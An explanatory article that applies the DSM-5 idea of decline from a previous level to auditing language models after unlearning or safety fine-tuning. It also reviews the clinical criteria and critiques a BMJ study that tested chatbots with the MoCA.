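# Detecting capability decline in AI models by comparison with an earlier baseline: the dementia criterion applied to unlearning and fine-tuning

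## What it means to say a model has declined

Capability decline in a language model, the kind of AI program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a drop in what the model can do compared with an earlier version of the same model. Developers often change a model after its first round of training to make it safer or to remove material it should not contain, and these changes can also remove abilities they did not mean to affect. Doctors have faced a similar measurement problem for much longer. When they suspect dementia, they have to work out whether the patient has lost ability, which a low test score alone cannot show.

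Suppose two women of 70 both score 60 out of 100 on a test of memory and reasoning, but only one of them has declined. Most people their age score at least 75. The first woman has found such tasks hard all her life, and at 40 she would also have scored about 60. The second was a structural engineer who checked load calculations for bridges. At 40 she would have scored above 90, and she can no longer follow calculations that she used to teach to trainees.

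Suppose two language models each answer 60% of the questions on a chemistry test correctly. Last week, Model A also scored 60%, but Model B scored 85%, and its developer has since trained it further. Someone who has only this week's results cannot tell which model has declined.

Two words keep these situations apart. A *deficit* is a score below a norm or standard, whatever the earlier level was. A *decline* is a drop from the same person's or model's own earlier level. If a customer requires 70% on the chemistry test, both models have a deficit of 10 points, and only model B has declined, by 25 points. Written out, with $s_{\text{now}}$ for the current score, $s_{\text{before}}$ for the earlier one and $c$ for the standard:

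$$\text{deficit} = c - s_{\text{now}}, \qquad \text{decline} = s_{\text{before}} - s_{\text{now}}$$

A single test measures $s_{\text{now}}$, and the customer supplies $c$. Neither gives any information about $s_{\text{before}}$, so a score of 60% could reflect a large decline, no change, or an improvement.

Decline can also occur without a deficit. A model that falls from 95% to 75% has declined, even though it still meets the customer's minimum score. Clinicians see the same pattern in high-functioning people with neurological disorders. Some may not get a single low score, according to *Improving the Methodology for Identifying Mild Cognitive Impairment in Intellectually High-Functioning Adults*, and the only sign of their disorder may be the absence of the above-average scores one would expect.

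The American psychiatric manual, DSM-5, defines dementia by decline from a previous level of cognitive function. In *Classifying neurocognitive disorders*, a review by members of the group that drafted the criteria, Sachdev, Blacker and colleagues (2014) use this criterion to separate dementia and related disorders from conditions present since birth or early life.

The distinction matters most for people whose scores were low to begin with. Adults with Down syndrome have varying degrees of lifelong intellectual disability and a raised risk of Alzheimer's disease, so a poor result could reflect either. *Adaptation of the Clinical Dementia Rating Scale for adults with Down syndrome* (Lessov-Schlaggar, del Rosario and colleagues, 2019) revises a standard dementia interview to separate the two. Caregivers are still asked whether the person has problems with memory or thinking, but they are now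 also asked whether the person has *always* had them. A current problem scores 1, and 1 is subtracted if the problem is lifelong, which leaves a decline score of 0. Other items use a graded scale. Suppose a man now rarely knows the day of the month (2 points) but at his best sometimes knew it (1 point). His decline score on that item is 1, whereas ordinary scoring would give him 2.

Applying this rule to language models is an analogy, and it borrows only the clinical choice of what to compare a score with. A model that can no longer answer a quarter of the chemistry questions it used to get right does not have dementia or a machine version of it. Most decline in patients comes from disease or injury, whereas the declines discussed here follow a *modification*, meaning any deliberate change to a trained model.

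### What a modification changes

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To produce a longer text, a program picks one token, adds it to the end and runs the calculation again.

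The calculation runs through a neural network, made of many simple processing units joined in layers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's *weights* as the numbers that represent the strength of the connections between these units. Training sets the weights. The training program shows the model a passage, checks how much probability the model gave to the actual next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more probable. After enough repetitions over enough text, the weights hold whatever the model has learned about grammar, chemistry or bridges, with no separate chemistry file that a developer could delete.

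A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of a model's weights at one moment. A developer who has kept the checkpoint from before a modification can load it, test it again, and compare it with the modified model. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026), which studies models that handle images as well as text, starts from a published checkpoint it calls Base, trains it on material about 60 people, and saves the result as a second checkpoint, Vanilla. Every attempt to make the model forget some of those people starts from Vanilla and is compared with Vanilla's scores. Base would be the wrong comparison because it has not had the training that the forgetting is meant to partly undo. The *pre-modification baseline* is the measured performance of the version that existed just before a modification, in this case Vanilla's scores.

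*Fine-tuning* means continuing to train an existing model on additional data, adjusting all or only some of its weights. Most chatbots have been through several rounds. Jurafsky and Martin describe a first stage of training on enormous amounts of text, a second on instructions paired with good responses, and a third on pairs of responses that people have marked as better or worse. *Safety fine-tuning* aims to make a model less likely to cause harm, and it often takes this last form. In one example from their textbook, the prompt is a request for help with embezzling money. One response is a refusal that mentions embezzlement is a felony, and the other is an explanation of how to create fake expense reports. Training makes the refusal more probable. It aims to change how the model responds, not to erase what the model has learned about expense fraud.

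*Unlearning* aims to remove specific content from a model. A person may ask a company to delete their data, or a developer may want to remove knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) follows the usual approach and divides the training data into a *forget set*, which the method should remove, and a *retain set*, which it should leave intact. The goal is a model that behaves as though it had learned from the retain set alone. The direct way to get one is to retrain from scratch without the forget set, and researchers judge success against this *retrained reference*. Retraining a large model for each request costs too much, so unlearning methods edit the existing model's weights.

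Unlearning methods work in several ways. Gradient ascent runs training in reverse on the forget set to make its passages less probable, and some versions add ordinary training on the retain set to limit the harm. Other methods treat the unwanted answer as the worse response in a pair, much as in safety fine-tuning. A third group steers the network's internal activity on forget-set material toward something neutral. All of these methods change weights that may also serve other purposes. Su, Shah and Le (2026) point out in *PreUnlearn* that the boundary between what to forget and what to keep is often unclear, because related and even distant information may be entangled in the model.

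### What a score depends on

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a standard way of marking them, and a model's score is usually the share of tasks it gets right. MMLU, a well-known example, has 15,908 four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to medicine. Random guessing gets about 25% on a test of this type, so model B's earlier 85% would be 60 points above chance, and its later 60% would be 35 points above.

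A capability score depends on the test conditions as well as the model's weights. Bengio and colleagues define capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently it performs them, "in specific conditions". For a language model, those conditions include the prompt and the method of choosing tokens, and a tester can change either one without changing the weights.

The *prompt* is the text that the model receives. For a chemistry question, it might contain only the question, or it might also include an instruction to reply with one letter or a few worked examples. Jurafsky and Martin note that listing the permitted answers and adding examples can both raise performance. The examples seem to help mainly by showing the task and the format, and even examples with wrong answers can help. A model that does badly on a question alone may therefore do better on the same question with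 a different prompt.

The other condition is how the program gets from probabilities to an actual token. *Greedy decoding* always takes the most probable token, so the same model with the same prompt gives the same text every time. *Sampling* draws a token at random according to the probabilities, as if with a loaded die, and two runs on one question can end in different answers. A setting called *temperature* controls how heavily the die is loaded. The network first gives each token $i$ a raw score $u_i$, and the program converts the raw scores into probabilities with the temperature $\tau$ as a divisor:

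$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

A low temperature stretches the differences between the raw scores and favours the leading token, and near zero the result is the same as greedy decoding. A high temperature evens the probabilities out. Jurafsky and Martin work through a case with four tokens whose raw scores are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. If those tokens were the answer letters of a multiple-choice question, the model would choose them with these probabilities:

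| Temperature | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

With the same weights throughout, if A is correct, greedy decoding earns the point on every run, while sampling at temperature 1 earns it 44% of the time. If B is correct, greedy decoding never earns the point, and sampling at temperature 1 earns it on about one run in three.

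If last week's test used worked examples and greedy decoding, and this week's used a bare question and a temperature of 1, some or all of model B's 25-point drop could come from the change in testing. A claim of decline requires testing both versions on the same questions under the same conditions, and finding a gap too large to be due to chance.

### The two audit questions

A real drop in capability, measured under the same conditions as the baseline, can be good or bad depending on what the developer was trying to do. After a modification, an *audit*, a formal review of a system against some standard, needs to check whether the change removed what the developer wanted gone and whether it damaged anything else.

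Suppose a developer modified model B to remove its knowledge of nerve agents. On a 100-question test, the model now gets 25 questions wrong that it previously got right, and it has gained no new correct answers. If all 25 were about nerve agents, the developer intended the decline. If they were about acids and the periodic table, the modification did harm and may also have failed to remove the knowledge of nerve agents. The score drops by 25 points in both cases, so an auditor has to score the questions about nerve agents separately from the rest.

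For unlearning, the forget set and the retain set already provide that split. Performance on the forget set should fall, and performance on the retain set should stay close to that of the original model. The target for the forget set is seldom zero, because a model that had never seen it would still get some of the questions right by guessing or from general knowledge. That model's score is the target. The first audit question therefore requires two comparisons. Comparing the modified model with the pre-modification baseline shows whether the score fell, and comparing it with a reference model retrained without the forget set shows whether the score fell to the right level. The retrained reference is mostly unavailable outside research, and Tiwary and colleagues treat it as a tool for evaluation only, impractical in real use.

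The second question is open-ended because "anything else" covers everything the model can do. Su and colleagues make it manageable by sorting material into three layers by distance from the forget set. The first is the forget set, where loss is intended, the second is other material from the same subject area, and the third is material from unrelated areas. For model B, the second layer might hold questions on pesticides, some of which are close chemical relatives of nerve agents, and the third might hold questions on Roman history. Each layer gets its own before-and-after comparison.

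Safety fine-tuning aims to remove a behaviour, so the first question becomes whether the model still complies with requests it should refuse. The second question concerns what the research literature calls the *alignment tax*. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines this as the model's score on a general set of tests before safety training minus its score on the same tests afterwards, which is the formula for decline given above. The "before" score comes from the model as it stood after its first stage of training. If a developer then taught the model to follow instructions before training it for safety, the tax includes the effects of both steps. To measure the effect of safety training alone, an auditor needs the checkpoint from between them.

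## How DSM-5 defines decline from a previous level

DSM-5, which the American Psychiatric Association published in 2013, largely replaces the term "dementia" with *major neurocognitive disorder* and adds a less severe diagnosis, *mild neurocognitive disorder*. Each diagnosis has four criteria, A to D, and a patient must meet all of them. Criterion A requires cognitive decline, criterion B concerns its effect on daily life, and criteria C and D exclude cases with a different explanation.

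### The four criteria

Criterion A requires a decline from an earlier level of performance in at least one of six areas of mental ability, called *cognitive domains*. Sachdev and colleagues list the abilities in each domain. The right-hand column gives examples of what the family of a retired structural engineer might notice.

| Domain | Abilities it covers | Possible sign of decline |
|---|---|---|
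| Complex attention | Sustained, divided and selective attention; processing speed | She loses the thread of a conversation if the radio is on |
| Executive function | Planning, decisions, working memory, flexibility | She can no longer cook a meal with several dishes |
| Learning and memory | Recall, recognition, long-term memory | She repeats a question she asked ten minutes ago |
| Language | Naming, word finding, fluency, grammar, comprehension | She says "the thing for the soup" when she means a ladle |
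| Perceptual–motor function | Visual perception, construction, coordination | She cannot put together a simple shelf |
| Social cognition | Recognising emotions, understanding other minds, insight | She makes cruel jokes and does not see that they hurt |

DSM-5 added social cognition to the list. Earlier criteria usually treated problems with it as a change of personality, but inappropriate behaviour can be a prominent sign of some neurocognitive disorders.

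Criterion A requires two kinds of evidence of decline. First, the engineer, a person who knows her well, or the clinician must be concerned that her abilities have dropped. Patients do not always mention such a concern, so the clinician may need to ask. Second, a test must show impairment. The manual prefers standardized neuropsychological testing, in which the patient does set tasks, such as recalling a list of words, and the examiner compares the result with the scores of a reference group. If that is not feasible, the clinician can use a short bedside assessment.

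DSM-5 describes the decline as "modest" for the mild disorder and "significant" for the major one, and leaves the judgement to the clinician. Its guideline for test scores uses *standard deviations* (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. For the mild disorder, the guideline is a score 1 to 2 SD below average, which is roughly the 16th to the 3rd percentile if scores follow a bell curve. For the major disorder, it is a score at least 2 SD below average. The average should come from people who match the patient in age, education, and cultural and linguistic background.

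Criterion B separates the two disorders by independence. A person with the major disorder needs help with at least the complex everyday tasks, such as paying bills or managing medicines. A person with the mild disorder still manages these tasks, though they may take more effort or require workarounds such as written lists. Psychiatric News' *Major and Mild Neurocognitive Disorder* (2013) calls the threshold between the two "inherently arbitrary", and Sachdev and colleagues agree that the categories divide a continuum.

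Criterion C rules out problems that occur only during delirium, a sudden state of confusion. Criterion D rules out problems that another mental disorder, such as major depression, explains better.

None of the criteria requires the decline to continue. Someone whose brain injury leaves her permanently below her earlier level, without any further loss, can still qualify for either diagnosis.

Eramudugolla, Mortby and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of a research diagnostic algorithm for DSM-5 neurocognitive disorders*, turned the criteria into yes-or-no rules and applied them to 1,644 Australians aged 72 to 78. For example, a person met the requirement for concern in criterion A by scoring above a cut-off on a questionnaire about memory change, having a similar report from a relative or friend, or having recently seen a doctor about thinking problems. A neurologist then reviewed everyone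 who met the rules for at least one diagnosis, and a psychiatrist independently reviewed 29 of the same cases. Their agreement was 0.79 for dementia but only 0.47 for the mild disorders, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This suggests that small declines are hard to judge even when two specialists have the same file.

### What changed from DSM-IV, and how ICD-11 differs

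DSM-IV (1994) already required a decline from a previous level. DSM-5 changed which losses count and how much they have to disrupt a person's life. The eleventh revision of the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases (ICD-11), like DSM-IV, sets a minimum of two domains but, like DSM-5, does not require memory loss. Its current entry, which Find-A-Code's *Dementia* reproduces, also describes the comparison with the previous level differently.

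| | DSM-IV dementia | DSM-5 major neurocognitive disorder | ICD-11 dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domains affected | Memory and at least one other | One or more | Two or more |
| Memory loss required | Yes | No | No |
| Effect on daily life | Significant impairment at work or in social life | Loss of independence | Significant interference with independence |
| What the person is compared with | Previous level | Previous level, with norms as a guideline for the test | What one would expect from age and premorbid level |

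DSM-IV's memory requirement suited Alzheimer's disease, in which memory usually fails early, but not diseases of the brain's blood vessels or of its frontal and temporal lobes, in which patients can lose other abilities while their memory stays fairly intact. A man who could no longer find words or follow a sentence but still had a good memory did not have dementia under DSM-IV. Under DSM-5, his language decline alone can be enough for a diagnosis of major neurocognitive disorder. ICD-11 would still require impairment in a second domain, as would the older American research criteria that *Subjective cognitive decline, mild cognitive impairment, and dementia*, a set of Brazilian recommendations, presents alongside DSM-5.

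The change to independence, by contrast, can exclude people whom DSM-IV would have included. Suppose a surgeon has to stop operating after small losses in memory and planning, but still runs her household without help. Her work has suffered significantly, which could satisfy DSM-IV, but under DSM-5 she has at most mild neurocognitive disorder.

In the Australian study, the wider definition of the losses had the larger effect. Clinicians diagnosed about 227 people with dementia under DSM-5 for every 100 they diagnosed under DSM-IV. The extra cases had milder problems with memory, language and daily tasks. The increase may not hold elsewhere, since field trials of DSM-5 had suggested similar rates under the two editions.

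A text revision, DSM-5-TR, appeared in March 2022. The American Psychiatric Association's *DSM-5-TR Neurocognitive Disorders Supplement* (2022) revised the diagnostic codes to record the severity of the major disorder, but did not change the general criteria for either disorder. The American Psychiatric Association's *DSM-5-TR Update* (2024) changed only the rules for particular causes. Patients can now receive a diagnosis of probable Alzheimer's disease even if another disease is contributing to their decline.

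ICD-11 goes further than DSM-5 by measuring impairment against what one would expect given the person's age and "general premorbid level of cognitive functioning", which makes the earlier level part of the standard for judging the current one. Another wording of the ICD-11 entry, in CISMeF's *Dementia*, mentions a decline from a previous level but doesn't refer to an expected level. However, ICD-11 gives clinicians little help in making this comparison. Jessen and Broich (2025), in *Dementia*, note that its psychiatric chapter describes each condition in narrative form without specific diagnostic criteria, and consider these descriptions too imprecise for selecting patients for drug trials.

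### A criterion about decline with a threshold based on norms

DSM-5 defines decline relative to a person's own earlier level, but the guideline for test scores compares the person with other people, so its threshold measures a deficit rather than a decline. The criterion and the threshold give the same result for someone who started near the average, but they can disagree badly for anyone who did not.

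Suppose Ruth's memory score was at the 98th percentile for her age when she was 60, and is at the 50th percentile for her age now that she is 72. Ordinary ageing cannot explain the change, because each score is relative to people her age. Her score has fallen by 2.05 SD, from 2.05 SD above the average to the average. But it is still 1 SD above the top of the mild range, so a clinician who relied on the guideline would miss her decline.

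Martin has scored at the 2nd percentile, 2.05 SD below the mean, all his adult life. His score falls in the range for major neurocognitive disorder even though he has not declined.

The size of the decline that a person needs before reaching a threshold depends on where she started. If $z_{\text{before}}$ is her earlier score in standard deviations above the average, and the threshold is $t$ standard deviations below it, then

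$$\text{decline needed} = \max(0,\; z_{\text{before}} + t)$$

with $t = 1$ for the mild range and $t = 2$ for the major one:

| Earlier percentile | Earlier score (SD from average) | Decline needed for mild range (SD) | Decline needed for major range (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98th | +2.05 | 3.05 | 4.05 |
| 84th | +1 | 2 | 3 |
| 50th | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 16th | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2nd | −2.05 | 0 | 0 |

The rest of criterion A gives Martin some protection, because anyone who has known him for years would say he has always been like this, so there should be no concern about a decline. But the clinician's own concern is enough to satisfy the criterion, and a hospital doctor who met Martin this morning may not know his history. If he has always needed help with his bills, he will seem to meet criterion B as well.

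Ruth's best protection is her clinician's judgement, because the manual offers its thresholds as guidelines. The 2022 supplement repeats a warning against using the criteria in a "rigid cookbook fashion". Norms adjusted for education help her a little. If people with her level of education score on average 0.7 SD above the general mean, with the same spread, Ruth is at about the 24th percentile among them, which is still too high for the mild range.

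A narrower reference group would bring the comparison closer to one with Ruth's own past. If the group were people who had also once scored at the 98th percentile, and most of them still scored near it, her present result would stand out. An online textbook from FSCJ, a state college in Florida, prints what appears to be a draft of the DSM-5 criteria, which lists "premorbid intellect" among the things the norms should allow for, but Sachdev and colleagues list only age, education and cultural and linguistic background.

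#### Evidence from people with high earlier ability

*Use of IQ-adjusted norms to predict progressive cognitive decline* (2004) tested this idea on 42 highly intelligent older people. None had an impairment by the standard norms for their age. After the researchers adjusted the scores for each person's IQ, eleven people had a memory impairment, nine had an impairment of executive function, and the other 22 scored in the normal range. Three and a half years later, some of the people with low adjusted scores had declined further, so the adjustment had detected at least some real problems that the standard norms had missed. The adjustment can also produce false alarms, because a person with a high IQ may always have had an average memory.

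High ability can hide the effects of existing disease. *Applying New Research Criteria for Diagnosis of Early Alzheimer's Disease* compared men with Alzheimer's disease who had different premorbid IQs. The men with higher IQs did better on a test of immediate visual and spatial memory, although a marker of disease activity in their spinal fluid was no different. Short screening tests can also miss disease in people of high ability. In *Cognitive Screening of Federal Public Leaders*, a study of a highly educated workforce, estimated IQ was the strongest positive predictor of scores.

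#### Evidence from people with Down syndrome

Martin's situation is common among adults with Down syndrome. According to *Cognitive Function during the Prodromal Stage of Alzheimer’s Disease in Down Syndrome*, their IQs before any dementia can range from 2 to 4 SD below the general average. A fixed cut-off such as 1.5 SD below the average would therefore flag people who have not declined. Norms from other people with Down syndrome do not solve the problem, because their earlier levels vary so much.

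Lessov-Schlaggar and colleagues measured how much this matters. They interviewed 22 adults with Down syndrome and their caregivers, using the dementia interview they had revised to allow for lifelong problems. Most of the adults were young for dementia, with an average age of 33. The researchers scored each person twice, once on current ability alone and once after allowing for premorbid ability:

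| | Current ability alone | After allowing for premorbid ability |
|---|---|---|
| People with at least "very mild" dementia | 21 of 22 | 9 of 22 |
| Average total score (0 to 18, higher is worse) | 4.41 | 1.68 |
| Median total score | 3 | 0.5 |

Twelve people's ratings changed from some degree of dementia to none. Ten of them had originally been rated "very mild", the lowest level above normal. The allowance also raised agreement between the two raters on judgement and problem solving from 0.55 to 0.82, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

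These results show that the rating depends strongly on the choice of comparison, but not that the nine remaining ratings were correct. The researchers strongly suspected early dementia in only two people. The allowance relied largely on what caregivers, mostly mothers, remembered about the person's best level. The sample may also have under-represented people in decline, because five of the nine families who turned down an invitation to the laboratory or withdrew had reported relatively high decline scores on an earlier questionnaire.

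#### Low scores in healthy people

Norm-based thresholds can also flag people of average ability, simply because a full assessment includes many tests. About 16% of healthy people score more than 1 SD below the average on any one test. If someone took ten tests whose results were independent of each other, the chance of at least one such score would be

$$1 - 0.84^{10} \approx 0.83$$

Real test results are correlated, so the true figure is lower, but Hessen (2025) confirms in *Mild cognitive impairment and neuropsychological examination* that healthy adults commonly have one or more scores this low. Two low scores in the same domain are much rarer. One study Hessen cites found them in fewer than 5% of healthy older adults, and some neuropsychologists now require two before counting a domain as impaired.

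That rule removes many accidental low scores, but it doesn't screen out people whose memory has always been poor, since they are likely to do badly on both memory tests.

Hessen also reports that in a Swedish study of people aged 60 to 95, 58% of those with mild cognitive impairment had normal cognitive function six years later. This diagnosis is close to DSM-5's mild disorder. Some of these people may have recovered from a treatable problem such as poor sleep. Others may never have declined, and a single assessment against norms could not have distinguished the two groups.

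#### Measuring the decline itself

DSM-5 allows a direct comparison with a patient's past performance. PsychDB, an online psychiatry reference, summarises the test requirement as either performance below the expected level or an observed decline over time. Sachdev and colleagues write that an earlier result on the same test can help clinicians assess decline. For probable Alzheimer's disease, the manual explicitly requires the evidence of decline in memory and another domain to come from a detailed history or repeated testing.

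Eramudugolla and colleagues had tested their Australian participants every four years, so their rules could use both low scores and decline. To meet the test requirement for the major disorder, a person needed either an average score at least 2 SD below the norm in one domain, or a change since the previous assessment at least 2 SD worse than the norm for change. Ruth would meet the second condition only if almost all of her decline had happened in the four years between assessments. Martin would still meet the requirement through his low score. Adding decline as an alternative identifies more of the people whom norms miss, but the rules would have to require evidence of decline from everyone to exclude the people whom norms wrongly flag.

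Few clinicians can require an earlier test result, because most patients have never taken the test before. Without one, clinicians have to estimate the patient's earlier level from indirect evidence, such as schooling, work history or relatives' memories. Sachdev and colleagues advise caution even when there are two results, because people often improve on a second attempt just from having taken the test once, scores vary from one occasion to the next, and there are few norms for how much healthy people change.

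### Delirium and depression

A person can fall well below their previous level without having major or mild neurocognitive disorder. Delirium is the clearest case. DSM-5 defines it as a disturbance of attention and awareness that is a change from the person's baseline, develops over hours or a few days, and tends to fluctuate during the day, often worsening in the evening. An illness, a drug, drug withdrawal, or a poison can cause it.

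Suppose a man of 80 with a severe infection does not know where he is on Tuesday evening and cannot repeat three words. On Wednesday morning he talks sensibly for an hour, and by the following week he is back to normal after treatment. A test on Tuesday evening would have shown a large and real decline, but Criterion C prevents a diagnosis of major neurocognitive disorder on that evidence. The diagnosis would become possible if he still had problems after the delirium cleared.

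The Australian researchers judged this by duration. A participant met criterion C if a relative or friend said the problems had begun at least six months earlier, or that any signs of delirium had lasted for less time than the cognitive change. Duration is a more useful guide than fluctuation because dementia with Lewy bodies, in which abnormal protein deposits build up in the brain, causes pronounced swings in attention and alertness, as delirium does.

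Depression is harder to separate from dementia because it can last for months. Depressed people may think slowly, concentrate badly and forget things, and some give up on test questions they could have answered. Clinicians have called this pattern *pseudodementia* or *depressive dementia*. Under criterion D, they do not diagnose a neurocognitive disorder if depression explains the problems better.

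Applying that criterion takes judgement, since a person can have depression and Alzheimer's disease at once. Eramudugolla and colleagues used a simple cut-off on a depression questionnaire and checked for any history of psychosis. They did not rely on the cut-off to decide difficult cases, so two doctors and a neuropsychologist discussed each person who had both a possible diagnosis and moderate to severe depression.

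Some commentators, Sachdev and colleagues report, reject the exclusion itself because they think depression can cause a distinct neurocognitive disorder. They argue that clinicians should treat depression as a possible cause, like Alzheimer's disease or brain injury, and not as a rival explanation that rules out the diagnosis. The working group replied that the neurocognitive category is only for conditions whose core feature is a cognitive problem. Many mental disorders, including schizophrenia and obsessive compulsive disorder, affect thinking but are not defined by poor thinking. The group argued that clinicians should consider these disorders when looking for an explanation, without merging separate conditions into one.

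The reply reasonably defends how DSM-5 sorts disorders, but it does not show that a depressed patient's decline is any less real. Treatability cannot be the dividing line either, because DSM-5 lists medication as a cause of neurocognitive disorder, and stopping a drug can reverse its effects. If a woman's memory score drops by 2 SD during a depression, she has declined from her previous level, and the two sides disagree only about what to call that decline.

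A 2018 systematic review of 18 follow-up studies, covering 284 people with pseudodementia, gives each side some support. At follow-up, 53% no longer met dementia criteria, which supports keeping their condition separate from dementia. But 33% had developed irreversible dementia, so a clinician who attributes a patient's decline to depression still has reason to retest the patient after the depression lifts.

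## Whether the clinical criterion carries over to language models

Clinicians usually have to estimate a patient's earlier level of performance from indirect evidence. A developer can test a language model before modifying it, so the DSM-5 comparison looks easier for a model than for a person. But a lower score afterwards shows a loss of capability only if several other conditions hold.

### The argument in four premises

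1. *Decline is a relation between two times.* A model has declined only if it can do less now than the same model could do earlier.
2. *The earlier version can be measured under the same conditions.* An auditor can give it the same questions, prompts and settings as the modified version.
3. *A score change beyond noise reflects a change in capability.* If the gap is larger than chance would produce, the model can do less than before.
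4. *The modification caused the change.* Nothing else that differed between the two tests explains the gap.

If all four hold, comparison with a pre-modification baseline can show that a modification reduced a capability.

Premise 1 defines "decline", so no experiment could refute it, although a study can fail to follow it. The other three premises are factual claims that may hold for some audits and not others.

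Premise 2 fails if nobody kept the earlier checkpoint, or if the auditor can no longer run it with the original settings. An old published score is a weak substitute when nobody knows which prompt produced it.

Premise 3 fails if the model still has an ability that the test no longer detects. Suppose model B now refuses a quarter of the chemistry questions. Its score drops by 25 points on every run, so noise cannot explain the change, but the model may still be able to answer every question.

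Premise 4 fails if something else changed at the same time. Suppose the developer removed model B's knowledge of nerve agents and, in the same week, compressed the model to run on cheaper hardware. Either step could have caused the drop. The auditor can find out which did by testing a copy with only one of the changes. A clinician can't do this, because there is no copy of the patient who never caught the infection.

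### A study that found decline without an earlier score

*Age against the machine* (Dayan, Uliel and Koplewitz, 2024), a study in the British medical journal BMJ, reported cognitive decline in chatbots. The researchers gave five chatbots the Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA), a 30-point screening test for early signs of dementia on which a score of 26 or more usually counts as normal. The chatbots got the same instructions as human patients, but in writing. In one task, patients tap whenever they hear the letter A. The researchers typed out the letters, and the chatbots marked each A with an asterisk or printed "tap".

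| Chatbot | Drawing and planning (of 5) | Delayed recall (of 5) | Time and place (of 6) | All other tasks (of 14) | Total (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 4o | 3 | 5 | 4 | 14 | 26 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 14 | 25 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 5 | 4 | 14 | 25 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 14 | 22 |
| Gemini 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 11 | 16 |

The researchers concluded that almost all the chatbots showed signs of mild cognitive impairment. "Older" versions, meaning those released earlier, scored lower than newer ones, and the researchers called age "a key determinant of cognitive decline". Because the two Gemini versions were less than a year apart, they wrote that the six-point gap between them might indicate "rapidly progressing dementia".

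The scores cannot show decline because the study was cross-sectional, meaning it compared different subjects and did not follow any of them over time. It gives a current score for Gemini 1.0 but no earlier one. Suppose a woman of 80 and her daughter of 55 take the MoCA on the same afternoon and score 16 and 22. The daughter's score does not measure what her mother could once do. Likewise, Gemini 1.5's score does not measure what Gemini 1.0 could do when Google released it.

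Treating the two versions as one model at different stages would not help, because the version with the lower score came first:

$$\text{decline} = s_{\text{before}} - s_{\text{now}} = 16 - 22 = -6$$

A negative decline is an improvement, in this case of six points.

The gap between the two ChatGPT versions is even weaker evidence. ChatGPT 4o scored one point higher, for copying a drawing of a cube, and it earned that point only after the researchers told it to draw with keyboard characters. They described the difference as a "minor loss of executive function" in ChatGPT 4.

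The scores do support a claim of deficit, since four of the five fell below the standard. *DiAbot*, a 2026 paper on dementia screening, cites them only as evidence that several models scored below the cut-off. Even so, the deficits depend partly on how well the test suits a chatbot. Claude correctly described how to join numbers and letters in order, but missed a point that would have brought its total to 26 because it could not draw the solution. Four of the chatbots also lost two points each on the questions about time and place because they gave the date correctly but not their physical location. Developers have since replaced all five chatbots, so the scores are now only of historical interest.

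#### How readers took the study

The study appeared in the BMJ's Christmas issue, which traditionally carries light-hearted research. The researchers ran real tests but described them playfully, observing that no chatbot had "aced" the MoCA, "in the parlance of one American president". They also stated that they used human terms only as a metaphor and did not mean that computer programs can have neurodegenerative diseases.

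Many readers took the joke seriously. The publisher's press release, BMJ Group's *Almost all leading AI chatbots show signs of cognitive decline*, acknowledged the differences between brains and language models, but its headline did not. HealthDay's *Chatbot "Brains" May Slow with Age* (2024) reported that AI programs appear to develop cognitive impairment "as they age". A post on the linguistics blog Language Log, also titled *Age against the machine*, said that several news outlets had taken the article literally.

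In the comments on that post, a reader, Haamu, objected that the study used "impairment" and "decline" as if they were synonyms, when "One is a status; the other is a process." Haamu pointed out that the older chatbots had been worse from the start. This criticism holds even if the article is a joke, because the researchers' disclaimer addresses only the idea that a chatbot could have a disease, and the study still has no earlier score for comparison.

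#### What counts as the same model

Testing Gemini 1.0 at its release and again a year later would have met premise 1. If Google had left the weights and settings alone, a drop would be unlikely, because stored weights do not wear out. However, a company can change the model behind a chatbot without changing its name. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reports that by 2023 GPT-4's behaviour had changed since its release. OpenAI said that most of its measures had improved but that performance on some tasks might have become worse. Any such drop would be decline in the sense used here, caused by the company's changes rather than the model's age.

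A modified model can show decline from an earlier baseline even if a sceptic regards the two as different models. A patient remains one person throughout an illness, while two checkpoints are separate files that can run side by side, but the comparison only needs one version to descend from the other. The modification must have started from the weights the auditor tested as the baseline. "Earlier" then means earlier in that line of descent, so the auditor can test both versions on the same day.

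### Matching the clauses of DSM-5 to an audit

No published audit standard for language models appears to build on the DSM-5 criterion, so there is no official way to translate its clauses. The following version uses model B, whose developer wanted to remove its knowledge of nerve agents:

| DSM-5 clause | Counterpart in an audit of model B |
|---|---|
| Decline in one or more cognitive domains | A drop from baseline in one or more subjects or types of task |
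| Concern from the patient, someone who knows her, or the clinician | Complaints from users, or the developer's own suspicion |
| Impairment on an objective test | Lower results on a benchmark that both versions take |
| Loss of independence in everyday tasks | Failure at work the model used to do, such as checking laboratory reports |
| No delirium or other mental disorder that explains the problem better | No fault or setting outside the weights that explains the drop |

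The six DSM-5 domains are a poor guide to what model B might lose, because they describe broad abilities such as memory and attention, whereas unlearning often targets a topic. Model B's developer wants it to forget everything about nerve agents and nothing else, a pattern that a neurologist would not expect to see in a patient. An auditor therefore needs to divide the test by subject as well as by type of task. The clause requires a decline in only one domain, and that part carries over well.

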